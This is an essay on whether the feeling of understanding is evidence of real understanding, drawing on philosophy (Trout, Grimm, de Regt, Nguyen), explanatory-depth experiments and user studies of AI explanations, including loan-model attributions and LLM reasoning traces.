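Of the 600 explanations that feel right, 400 (67 per cent) are accurate, compared with 25 per cent of the 400 that don't. The feeling is therefore evidence, because an explanation that feels right is more likely to be accurate than one picked at random. But if she accepted every explanation that felt right, a third of those she accepted would be inaccurate. That error rate might be acceptable when she is choosing a film, but it is too high when she is deciding whether to take a second job.

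In general, if p is the proportion of explanations that are accurate, h the proportion of accurate ones that feel right, and f the proportion of inaccurate ones that feel right, then

probability that an explanation that feels right is accurate = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

The feeling is evidence of accuracy whenever h is greater than f, unless all the explanations are accurate or none are. How far she can trust it also depends on p. If only 10 per cent of the explanations she meets are accurate, then 80 accurate ones and 360 inaccurate ones will feel right, so only 18 per cent of those that feel right will be accurate. If 90 per cent are accurate, the figure is 95 per cent.

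Even if Trout is right that most experiences of understanding in history have been counterfeit, the feeling could still be evidence. In the case where only 10 per cent of explanations are accurate, most experiences of understanding are counterfeit, yet the feeling raises the probability that an explanation is accurate to 18 per cent. To show that the feeling isn't evidence, Trout would have to show that a false explanation has been about as likely to satisfy people as a true one. That would also require counting the false explanations that never felt right to anyone, and most of those have probably left no trace.

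### Grimm on background beliefs

Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, gives a more favourable account of the feeling. He thinks people have a special capacity for grasping what depends on what, and that using it brings a distinctive, enjoyable experience. Someone who grasps a dependence can anticipate how a change in one thing will change another. This is close to Woodward's idea of being able to answer what-if questions, but Grimm describes a capacity in the person.

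Grimm admits that this capacity makes spectacular mistakes. Astrologers, alchemists and conspiracy theorists all seem to have "grasped" incredible things. But he thinks this shows only that the capacity is at best "conditionally reliable". The quality of people's background beliefs largely determines whether they grasp a real dependence. Similarly, a shop till can add correctly and still give the wrong total if someone has entered the wrong prices.

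Grimm returned to the subject in "Reliability and the Sense of Understanding", a chapter in a volume on scientific understanding edited by de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009). He has also defended Trout against Zagzebski, because he agrees with Trout that people don't always know whether they understand.

Good background beliefs could help in two ways. Someone who knows how lenders work will think of better explanations, which raises p. She will also notice more flaws in bad ones, which lowers f. Suppose the broker who has sent hundreds of applications to the first lender hears that it refused the applicant because of "low income". He remembers several low earners from other postcodes whom it approved, so the explanation doesn't feel right to him, although it felt right to the applicant.

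Grimm's condition is more useful than the empty reading of Trout's concession, because we can check background beliefs without first knowing whether the new explanation is true. We know that the mechanic knows about engines, for example, because she has repaired a lot of them. But we can't tell from the feeling itself whether the condition holds. The applicant's brother, who believes that bankers are punishing the town, relies on background beliefs that seem as solid to him as the mechanic's do to her.

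Opaque models make this harder because few people have background beliefs about how such a model reaches its decisions. People may rely instead on what they know about human loan officers. A human officer might well refuse someone because of a low income, so "low income" may feel right. On Grimm's view, the applicant's capacity to grasp dependence could be working perfectly and still mislead her, because she is thinking of the wrong sort of system.

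Training might make the feeling more reliable. Trout cites a 1987 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which people lost their overconfidence after rigorous feedback on their answers. He doubts that this helps much, since scientists, like everyone else, seldom get such feedback on their explanations. Ylikoski is also cautious, because research on reading shows that people find it hard to learn to judge how well they have understood a text.

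Ylikoski would rather have people rely less on the feeling by making their explanations more explicit. He recommends setting out the whole argument and saying exactly which alternative the explanation is meant to rule out. If the lender's staff had to write "the model refused her instead of approving her because she earns under £25,000", they might notice that this implies she would have got the loan on a higher salary. They could then test this by entering a higher salary.

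### De Regt's reply, and what remained in dispute

De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, criticises Trout's argument and argues that understanding, conceived pragmatically, still matters for gaining knowledge. De Regt ties understanding to skill in using theories, whereas Trout's evidence concerns only the feeling of understanding.

De Regt and Trout both denied that the feeling of understanding is understanding. They disagreed mainly about Trout's claim that what makes an explanation good has nothing to do with the people who use it. In *The Epistemic Value of Understanding*, de Regt argues against both Hempel and Trout that pragmatic aspects of explanation are crucial if science is to achieve its aims. Even a true theory would produce no predictions or further theories if no scientist could use it. Trout can accept this much, because he too values explanations for leading to better theories.

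Trout answered de Regt in 2005. Newman finds that both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. But Trout treats understanding as an objective property of the person who has it, while de Regt lets the standard vary with the context. Trout also expects a good explanation to be at least approximately true, which de Regt does not. Neither uses the feeling of understanding as the test. In *The psychology of scientific explanation* (2007), Trout warns that people often mistake this feeling for a cue of genuine understanding.

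The feeling of understanding could be evidence of the skill even though the two are distinct, just as smoke is evidence of fire. If people who feel that they understand something can usually answer questions about it, the feeling would be useful evidence even on de Regt's account. Whether they usually can is a question for experiments, and de Regt's argument doesn't settle it.

Even if the feeling of understanding is good evidence of one skill, it may be bad evidence of another. Ylikoski warns that scientists can confuse understanding a theory with understanding the phenomenon it is about. An economist who has worked for years to master a difficult model of markets may rightly feel that she understands something, but she may understand only the model. Similarly, the lender's staff may feel that they understand the machine-learning model when they understand only the £25,000 rule.

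### When someone sets out to produce the feeling

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) asks what happens when someone tries to produce the feeling of understanding, a case the dispute has not covered so far. He hypothesizes that people use this feeling, which he calls clarity, as a "thought-terminating heuristic", a rule of thumb for deciding when they have thought enough. His main argument is that this would explain a range of findings from psychology, history and sociology, but he says the hypothesis needs further testing.

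Nguyen doesn't think people are foolish to use this rule, because they face far more questions than they have time to investigate and need a quick sign that it is safe to move on. He objects that Trout's advice to ignore the feeling and rely on predictions and tests suits inquirers with almost unlimited time. That may be a good way to think about science, which communities pursue over generations, but it doesn't much help someone deciding how to vote or where to borrow money.

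But if people stop thinking when something feels clear, anyone who can produce that feeling can stop them before they find the flaws. One simple way to produce it is to make a claim easy to take in. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argue that trusting such ease is often sensible if people meet more true statements than false ones. Trusting it works better as the share of true statements rises, just as the feeling of understanding became more trustworthy when p went up.

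A more ambitious manipulator imitates the whole experience of understanding. Nguyen distinguishes the moment when scattered facts seem to fit together from the continuing pleasure of being able to explain new things quickly. A system of thought can provide both without being true, as long as it seems convincing until people stop examining it.

Manipulators also have an advantage over honest explainers, because they can change an explanation's content to make it more satisfying. For example, a dishonest lender can leave out the awkward fact that its model ignores any income above £30,000, which an honest lender would have to mention if it were relevant to the applicant's question.

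Suppose someone polishes the inaccurate explanations among the 1,000 until 75 per cent of them feel right, and leaves the accurate ones alone. Now 375 inaccurate explanations feel right along with the same 400 accurate ones, so only about 52 per cent of those that feel right are accurate. A reader who relies on this feeling would do almost as well by tossing a coin. But she won't notice any loss, because 775 explanations now feel right to her instead of 600, and she will probably think she understands more than before.

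Honest explainers can polish their work too, but this only partly offsets the harm. Even if they made every accurate explanation feel right, the proportion of explanations that feel right and are accurate would rise only to 57 per cent (500 out of 875), because 375 inaccurate ones would still feel right.

Nguyen's first example is the political worldview of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, as the researchers Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described it. Limbaugh presented politics as a struggle between his own side and a network of hostile elites, which gave his listeners a quick explanation for almost any disagreement. He could also predict that the news media would accuse him of lying. When they did, his listeners had a further reason to trust him, and his theory felt even clearer because it explained the accusation so easily. Nguyen also quotes someone who believes the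 earth is flat and who said that the universe now felt "more manageable".

Nguyen's second example comes from a university where he once worked. Lecturers entered students' test scores into a database, and the scores counted as evidence that a course taught skills such as critical thinking and moral reflection. The department and the university then used the scores as evidence that the university was living up to its core values. Nguyen could see exactly how each number supported the next, and he could produce justifications that everyone in the system accepted. This gave him a sense of understanding how well the university taught, although a multiple-choice test may be a poor measure of moral reflection. The administrators had good reasons for wanting standard numbers, and nobody had to intend to create an illusion of understanding.

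Explanations of models could likewise become more satisfying and less accurate without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a lender tries out several explanations of its refusals and keeps whichever one leads the most customers to say that they understand. If nobody compares the explanations with the model, the lender may choose "low income" even when the model refused people because of their postcode, since the postcode explanation leaves more customers puzzled.

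Nguyen advises becoming suspicious of ideas that are too satisfying, as many people have become suspicious of snacks that are too delicious. This is good advice if it means checking further. If an explanation that feels right has only a 52 per cent chance of being accurate, the feeling is no reason to stop checking, but it is no reason to reject the explanation either. The feeling would count against an explanation only if inaccurate explanations were more likely than accurate ones to feel very clear. If there were equal numbers of each, and 30 per cent of the inaccurate ones and 10 per cent of the accurate ones felt very clear, only a quarter of the very clear ones would be accurate. Nguyen gives a reason to expect something like this where manipulators are at work, but he has no figures, and some true explanations are also very clear.

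People can correct a misleading sense of clarity most easily where mistakes are obvious. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges will find out it is wrong when their bridges fall down. Nguyen thinks that manipulators therefore do better with moral questions, or with scientific and social questions that most people cannot check. An applicant who has only a letter of refusal cannot check her lender's explanation either.

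## Experiments on how well people judge their own understanding

Ylikoski preferred the experiments in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002) to Trout's evidence. In these experiments, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices and then to explain them. They found that people tend to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

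### Rating, explaining and rating again

The basic procedure, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* outlines, went like this:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these things work, saying how each step causes the next, and rated their understanding again.
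4. They answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could answer, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating.
5. They read an expert's account, rated their original understanding in the light of it, and then rated how well they understood the device now.

The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students, and the second had 33. Participants rated their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it. Their ratings rose after they read an expert's account, so failing at the task had not simply made them reluctant to give high ratings.

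The psychologist Steven Sloman told Cook, in *You Do Not Think Alone*, that people's average first rating was around the middle of the scale, so they did not start out claiming to be experts. The drop in ratings is also sometimes small. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports an online version with 240 people, in which the average rating for the device a person had explained fell from 3.99 to 3.60.

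Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge. People rated how well they knew the capitals of various countries, the plots of films or how to cook pasta, and then had to produce what they claimed to know. They judged this knowledge much more accurately than people judge their explanations. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes the illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. Trout's argument lacked this contrast, which suggests that people misjudge their explanations in particular rather than everything they know.

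### Why explanations might be special

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes of the illusion. One is that people confuse what they can see with what they remember. Someone can work out a good deal about a bicycle by looking at it, and may not notice how much of her understanding depends on having it in view. In line with this, the illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts.

People also confuse levels of explanation. Someone who knows that a car's brakes press pads against a disc may feel she knows how brakes work, without knowing how her foot moves the pads. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that ordinary English encourages this confusion. A person who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how the speaker uses radio waves.

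The other two causes are that an explanation has no obvious end and that people seldom have to give a full one. One can always ask how the next part down works, whereas a person either can or cannot name the capital of Peru. People tell stories and follow recipes far more often than they give full explanations, so they find out where they get stuck.

Another possibility, raised by Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, is that people misread the first request for a rating. Someone might honestly answer 6 because she thinks the experimenter is asking whether she can use a zipper, then honestly answer 3 after writing an explanation and learning what the experimenter meant. Her rating would have dropped because she reinterpreted the question, not because she changed her mind about how well she understands zippers.

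Two of Meyers and colleagues' experiments suggest that misreading the question accounts for some of the effect. Both used the same six devices, but only the second included an instruction to consider whether one could state precisely how each step causes the next. First ratings averaged 3.99 without that instruction and about 3.5 with it. The comparison is rough because the participants were different people, but the gap is as large as the usual drop after explaining. Ratings still fell after explaining in the second experiment, so misreading the question cannot account for the whole effect.

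### Explaining one thing and doubting another

The usual interpretation of the illusion is that explaining a zipper shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers. Meyers and colleagues tested this by asking people to re-rate all six items after explaining only one. The second and third experiments also had a comparison group, who typed out a dull description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The third experiment kept two of the devices and added snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. Ratings fell by these amounts on the seven-point scale:

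| Experiment | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | All items, after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Explaining how a helicopter flies made people less sure that they understood zippers. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else works better than explaining the thing itself, because the pattern varied from item to item. In the second experiment, people who had explained nothing also became less sure, by about half as much. Many earlier studies had no such comparison group, so they probably overstated the effect of explaining. One of these, an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson, had already found that the drop in confidence spread to topics people hadn't explained.

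Writing about helicopters cannot show a person a gap in her knowledge of zippers. Meyers and colleagues suggest two other interpretations. In the linked illusions model, people hold a separate illusion about each thing, but failing to explain one makes them feel ignorant about the rest as well. In the general overconfidence model, explanations are not special, and failing at one lowers people's confidence in everything. The second model would return to Trout's original view, and it would not explain the contrast with recipes and capitals.

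Some of the results fit neither model well. In the third experiment, people who explained how snow forms felt they understood snow slightly better afterward, yet they lowered their ratings for everything else. They had no new sense of ignorance about snow that could have spread to the other topics. Roeder and Nelson similarly found that explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do, lowered ratings for other topics. Perhaps writing any explanation reminds people how much a full one contains, and they then apply that stricter standard to whatever they are asked about next.

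Another weakness is that more people dropped out of the explaining group than the copying group, and the explainers who stayed may have been unusually reflective. Meyers and colleagues answer that the effect was smaller in the third experiment, where this imbalance was greater.

A fall in ratings does not by itself show that the first rating was too high, since people might have judged themselves correctly and then lost confidence. To show that they overrated themselves, we need to test what they know. Rebecca Lawson's *The science of cycology* (2006) reports such a test for bicycles. Many of the people she tested thought that the chain goes round the front wheel as well as the back one, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. Cyclists and people who could see a bicycle during the test made fewer mistakes, but both groups still made some.

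### What makes a bad explanation satisfying

In these experiments people judged understanding they already had, whereas the refused applicant has to judge whether an explanation she has been given is any good. Deena Weisberg and colleagues studied this second kind of judgment in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008).

One example was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble seeing things from another point of view. The bad one was only a restatement of the effect, that people make mistakes about what others know. Some participants read these explanations alone, and others read them with an added claim that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. The added claim doesn't explain the effect, because every mental process happens somewhere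 in the brain.

Adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations raised their ratings from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying among 81 people with no training in the subject. It also raised the ratings given by 22 students who were taking a neuroscience course. It did not raise the ratings given by 48 experts, who even rated good explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. This is roughly what Grimm's view predicts, since the experts had the background beliefs they needed to see that the neuroscience was irrelevant, and the students still had too few of them after a few months of lectures.

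Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) later ran ten replications of an earlier experiment on pictures of brains, with nearly 2,000 people, and found that the pictures had little or no effect. The words do have an effect, even when they are not about the brain. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016) that people also prefer explanations in other sciences when these contain irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. A loan applicant may likewise be impressed by a mention of "gradient-boosted trees" in a refusal letter, though the phrase doesn't explain why the lender refused her.

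Simplicity is harder to distrust than a long word, because it is often a real merit. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), Lombrozo asked people to diagnose aliens with two symptoms. An alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that caused one each. Suppose that the single disease affects 1 alien in 100, and that each of the others affects 1 in 5, independently. The chance of having both of the others is 1 in 25, so the two-disease diagnosis is four times as probable as the simple one.

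People took such figures into account, but they needed disproportionately strong evidence before they gave up the simpler diagnosis. Those who chose it when it was improbable also tended to overestimate later how common the single disease was, which would make the next simple diagnosis seem even more likely to them.

The preference is often sensible. If each of the three diseases affected 1 alien in 100, the single disease would be a hundred times as probable as the pair. When Lombrozo gave people unambiguous information that the two-disease diagnosis was more probable, they chose it. But someone who receives an explanation of a lender's model doesn't know how often such models rely on one factor and how often on several. "Low income" will seem more likely to her than "low income and high debt, either of which is enough", and she has no figures to correct that impression.

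### The same text through a chatbot

*Overconfidence without Understanding* tests whether getting explanations from a chatbot affects how well people judge their own understanding. The experimenters divided 102 university students into three groups and gave them all the same four questions. One group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned answers fixed in advance. Another group received the same answers directly, and a control group received no answers. The students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations, and then rated them.

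The gap between students' predictions and their later self-ratings was largest in the chatbot group. These students also wrote less accurate explanations than those who received the texts directly, according to human coders and automatic measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning.

Because the texts were identical, the difference must have come from how the students got the answers, not from the chatbot's answers being worse or more flattering. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* offers one possible explanation, that people count whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge. The students may also simply have read less carefully when the answer came in a chat window. A hundred students in three groups is a small sample. The gap may have been wider in the chatbot group because they predicted too high, or because they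 predicted much as the others did but wrote worse answers and noticed. Either way, their predictions were a poor guide to what they could do.

This experiment is about explanations that a machine-learning model gives on any subject. Chromik and colleagues (2021) had already looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of a model's own decisions.

### When the feeling is some guide

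The feeling of understanding still has some value. In Weisberg's study, every group, including the untrained one, found the good explanations more satisfying than the bad ones. In the earlier formula, h was greater than f, although irrelevant neuroscience raised f.

Research on reading gives a rough idea of how reliable such feelings are. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each, and then take a test. John Dunlosky and Amanda Lipko (2007) put the average correlation between rating and score at about 0.27, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On the measure usually used in this research, a correlation of 0.27 means that when a reader rated two texts differently and scored differently on them, she did better on the one she thought she understood better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

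A feeling of sudden insight is a more reliable sign of being right, at least with puzzles. Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016) found that solutions that came to people suddenly were correct more often than those they worked out step by step, and Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2021) found that a stronger "aha" predicted a correct solution. This fits Gopnik's idea that the feeling is a reward for real discoveries. But once someone finds the answer to a word puzzle, they can see that it fits, which is true of few explanations.

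People can also attribute the feeling to the wrong thing. In a 2020 experiment, Laukkonen and colleagues showed people factual claims with one word scrambled. People were more inclined to believe a claim when they unscrambled the word, although solving an anagram is no evidence that the claim is true. They might likewise be more inclined to believe an explanation that takes a little effort to decode.

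How well people judge their own understanding varies a good deal with the subject. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, an international survey, asked people whether they could explain various concepts and then had them pick the scientifically accepted definition and explanation from three options each. Over 70 per cent said that they could explain healthy nutrition, and at least 63 per cent picked correctly. Over 70 per cent also said that they could explain climate change, but 41 per cent picked correctly. A guess has a one in three chance of being right, so if everyone who did not know the answer guessed, only about 12 per cent knew it.

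Even the nutrition result is limited evidence that people can judge their own understanding, because the two percentages could match while many of the confident people were wrong and many of the doubtful ones were right.

Expertise helped people judge explanations containing irrelevant neuroscience, but it does not always help them judge their own understanding. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Keil found that people with more education judged their understanding of generally familiar topics accurately but overestimated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied at university. They did not realise how much they had forgotten. Expertise may therefore help people more in judging a written explanation than in judging what they could explain from memory.

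### Whether people can learn to judge better

Having to explain something lowers people's confidence that they understand it. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked people either to explain in detail how a policy would work or to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Explaining the policy made people feel they understood it less well and moderated their attitudes, while listing reasons did not moderate them. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the work three times. People again reported understanding less after explaining a policy, but their attitudes did not change. The loss of confidence therefore seems robust, but the effect on attitudes is less certain.

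Someone who lowers all her ratings by a point still cannot tell which things she understands. Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson (2003) had people summarise each text before judging how well they understood it. When people wrote the summaries straight after reading, their judgements were about as poor as usual, but after a delay the correlation between their judgements and their test scores rose to around 0.6. This is equivalent to picking the better-understood of two texts 80 times in 100. The delay probably helps because people can still repeat the wording soon after reading, but later have to rely on what they took in. This suggests that just after a customer has read a letter is a bad time to ask whether she understood it, although most surveys ask then.

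However, waiting and then explaining can reveal only gaps in a person's understanding. If the applicant waits a week and then tells a friend that the lender refused her because she earns too little, she won't get stuck, because a short false explanation is very easy to reproduce. To find out that it is false, she needs outside feedback, such as the result of a second application with a higher salary on the form.

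Rigorous feedback removed overconfidence in the study by Arkes and colleagues that Trout cites, but feedback only works if people accept it. The National Academies' *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes a student who feels she has understood the material and then gets a low mark. She may well question the fairness of the test before she doubts that she understood the material.

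## What users of AI explanations feel they understand and what they can do

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of studies that test AI explanations on people, found that these studies most often examine whether explanations help users understand a model. They often ask users to rate how well they understand the system on a five- or seven-point scale. Such a rating alone measures only a sense of understanding. Rozenblit and Keil began with a similar rating but then tested it.

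A common test of what users can do is forward simulation, in which a person sees a new input, often with an explanation, and predicts what the model will output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also describes counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes one feature of the input so that the model gives a different output. We have to compare scores on these tasks with the scores people would get by guessing, because someone who predicts half of a model's yes-or-no decisions correctly may know nothing about the model.

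Buschmeier and colleagues expect people's ratings of their own understanding to differ from what they actually understand. They think people are more likely to misjudge whether they comprehend something than whether they know how to do it. Similarly, Rozenblit and Keil's participants misjudged how well they could explain things more than how well they knew recipes.

### Confidence before and after a test

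*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to explanations of a model. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the borrower's risk of default. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower.

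The explanations were feature attributions from SHAP. Table cells were red for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents took 7 percentage points off the starting figure of 32 per cent. Participants could view more requests or invent one and see what the model predicted.

The 107 online participants first spent five minutes with the predictions alone, then up to ten minutes with the attributions. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about its outputs, and finally saw their marks. Another 40 people, recruited through a university mailing list, skipped the first step and did the rest on a video call with a researcher. After each step everyone rated their understanding out of 7:

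| Rating given after | Online (107 people) | Supervised (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | 4.33 | not asked |
| Seeing the attributions | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their marks | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Six of the test questions asked for the predicted risk in one of five bands, and two asked which of three requests was the riskiest or the safest. Someone guessing would average about 1.86 correct answers. The online participants averaged 2.66 and the supervised ones 2.85, so both groups had learned something, but not much.

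The online participants stayed confident after writing an explanation and taking the test, and lost confidence only when they saw their marks. The supervised participants lost confidence earlier, when they had to write an explanation, as people did in the original experiments. They also worked harder, spending an average of 9.8 minutes with the attributions, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online participants. Perhaps writing an explanation shows people the gaps in their understanding only if they make a serious attempt at it. But the two groups came from different places, so they may have differed in other ways.

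Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how people went wrong. Each attribution explained one prediction, but participants had to work out the model's general behaviour. They tended to infer a rule from an odd case, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and to miss that another fact, such as gender, had also affected the prediction.

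We can't tell from the study whether the attributions helped people predict, because everyone who took the test had seen them. Extra time with the table could also explain part of the rise from 4.33 to 4.75. The low scores don't prove that the ratings were too high. On the scale that participants learned, a 4 meant understanding which features matter more than others, and someone could know that and still put a risk of 68 per cent in the wrong band. The better evidence of overconfidence is that 67 per cent of the online participants lowered their ratings after seeing their results.

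### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no new information. The term comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who found that people often grant a small favour even when the reason given is empty, such as "because I have to make copies" from someone asking to go first at the photocopier.

Placebic explanations are useful as controls in experiments, like dummy pills in drug trials. If people find an empty explanation as satisfying as a real one, their satisfaction doesn't come from the real one's content.

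Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the age at which someone should start claiming an American Social Security pension to receive the most money over a lifetime. An online calculator supplied the right answers. Participants practised on ten cases, then took a test of ten more without help and with a bonus for accuracy.

During practice, one group of 63 saw only the right answers, and the other two groups of 63 also got comments from an "AI agent". For a single person with a long life ahead, the placebic comment was that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The participant already knew this, because the screen had just shown that 70 was right. The informative comment was that people with long lifespans should file later to increase their monthly payments, a rule the participant could apply to the next case.

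On the test, the group with informative comments was wrong by 2.52 years on average, the group with no comments by 2.87 and the group with placebic comments by 3.05. The informative group was significantly more accurate than the placebic group (p = 0.0025), but not significantly more accurate than the group with no comments (p = 0.0733). It earned significantly larger bonuses than both. Accuracy and bonuses could give different results because each choice lost a quarter of its bonus per year of error, so errors beyond four years didn't reduce the bonus further. The evidence that informative comments were better than placebic ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were better than no comments.

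The two groups that received comments were within half a point of each other in their satisfaction with the agent, on a seven-point scale. A designer relying on this measure would have had no reason to prefer the comments that taught people something. But two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and people can enjoy an agent without thinking they have learned anything.

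Three other statements dealt more directly with whether the comments had helped participants understand the cases and given them insight for later ones. The informative comments scored slightly higher on these, but the study was too small to show whether the two kinds of comment differed or were equivalent. It therefore shows that people can like empty explanations as much as useful ones, but not that both make people feel they understand equally well.

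These helpfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.32 with test error, meaning that people who made smaller errors tended to rate the comments as more helpful. However, participants gave the ratings after the test, during which they had been shown the right answer to each case. Like Chromik's participants, they may have based their ratings on how well they had scored.

Shymanski and colleagues had expected people to prefer placebic, or empty, comments to none, but the group given them was not significantly more satisfied with its practice than the group without comments. The earlier results they review are mixed. In a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones did in a system that recommended healthy choices. Bingjie Liu found in 2021 that placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when people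 thought a machine had.

The pension experiment also differs from most cases of explaining an opaque model. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, and the comments explained a calculator that follows known rules. Participants were mainly learning about pensions.

### Judging answers that may be wrong

Users of a language model need to tell whether its answer is right. They seldom need to predict the answer, because they can ask the model for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help users judge answers. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow an argument about a problem but not to solve it.

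Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups, also of 25, saw the answers with either the reasoning R1 had written before answering, a summary of that reasoning, a justification arguing that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

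Palod and colleagues report how many right answers each group accepted (the recall) and how many of all its judgements were correct (the accuracy). We can work out from these how many wrong answers each group accepted. Let h be the proportion of right answers that people accepted and f the proportion of wrong ones. Since half the answers were right,

accuracy = (h + 1 − f) / 2, and so f = 1 + h − 2 × accuracy.

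For the group that saw only answers, f = 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, or about 53 per cent. The table below gives f for the other groups. Its last column gives the percentage of responses in which people said the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | Found the text helpful |
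|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% | not asked |
| One-sided justification | 75% | 58% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 72% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% | 64% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

Palod and colleagues also report these acceptance rates directly, with figures that differ by about a point. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", because people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

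That overstates their data. The one-sided justification raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, but of right answers by 14. Text that only persuaded would have raised both about equally. People who read the arguments for and against judged as many answers correctly as people who read the full reasoning, and they accepted the fewest wrong answers. That matters most when accepting a wrong answer does serious harm.

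Even these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so two similar groups could easily differ by 7 points by chance. The main report of the results includes no significance tests.

The best kind of explanation also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose nine answers in ten were right, and people still accepted right answers and wrong answers each at the same rate as before. Readers of the one-sided justification would judge about 72 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 66 per cent for readers of both sides. Someone who accepted every answer without reading the explanations would be correct on 90 per cent.

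Users most often rated the one-sided justification as helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer. But it could not have been a record of how R1 got there, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it afterwards, on instructions to explain why the answer was correct. Users least often found the full reasoning helpful, although it was the only text R1 had produced on the way to its answer. Even that text may not faithfully describe how R1 reached the answer.

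Finding a text helpful was weak evidence that the answer was right when the text was the full reasoning, and hardly any evidence when it was a one-sided justification. When people found the full reasoning helpful, the answer was right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when they did not. For the one-sided justification, the figures were 51 and 47 per cent. We would expect this from Nguyen's account, since a writer whose job is to make every answer look right will make the wrong ones feel clear too.

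### What a rating alone leaves out

Many people find charts of feature attributions hard to read. For *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol write a short text explaining each of seven charts. The charts explained models for tasks such as assessing credit risk and finding defects in circuit boards. Each of 128 participants saw every chart once with the text and once without it.

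With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5. Trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts, and an earlier run with 63 people and an older language model gave similar results.

The texts may have taught people to read the charts, made them feel they could, or persuaded them of something false. Any of these would raise the rating, and the study included no test to distinguish them. For example, one chart used arrows to show how a patient's characteristics moved the predicted risk of death. The researchers could have asked participants which change would lower that risk, and compared the answers with and without the text.

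There was no placebic text either, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from having any fluent paragraph beside the chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also instructed to mention any known improvements in accuracy, so in the text for the circuit-board chart it wrote that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. This is a reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't explain how the model works. The understanding rating rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points.

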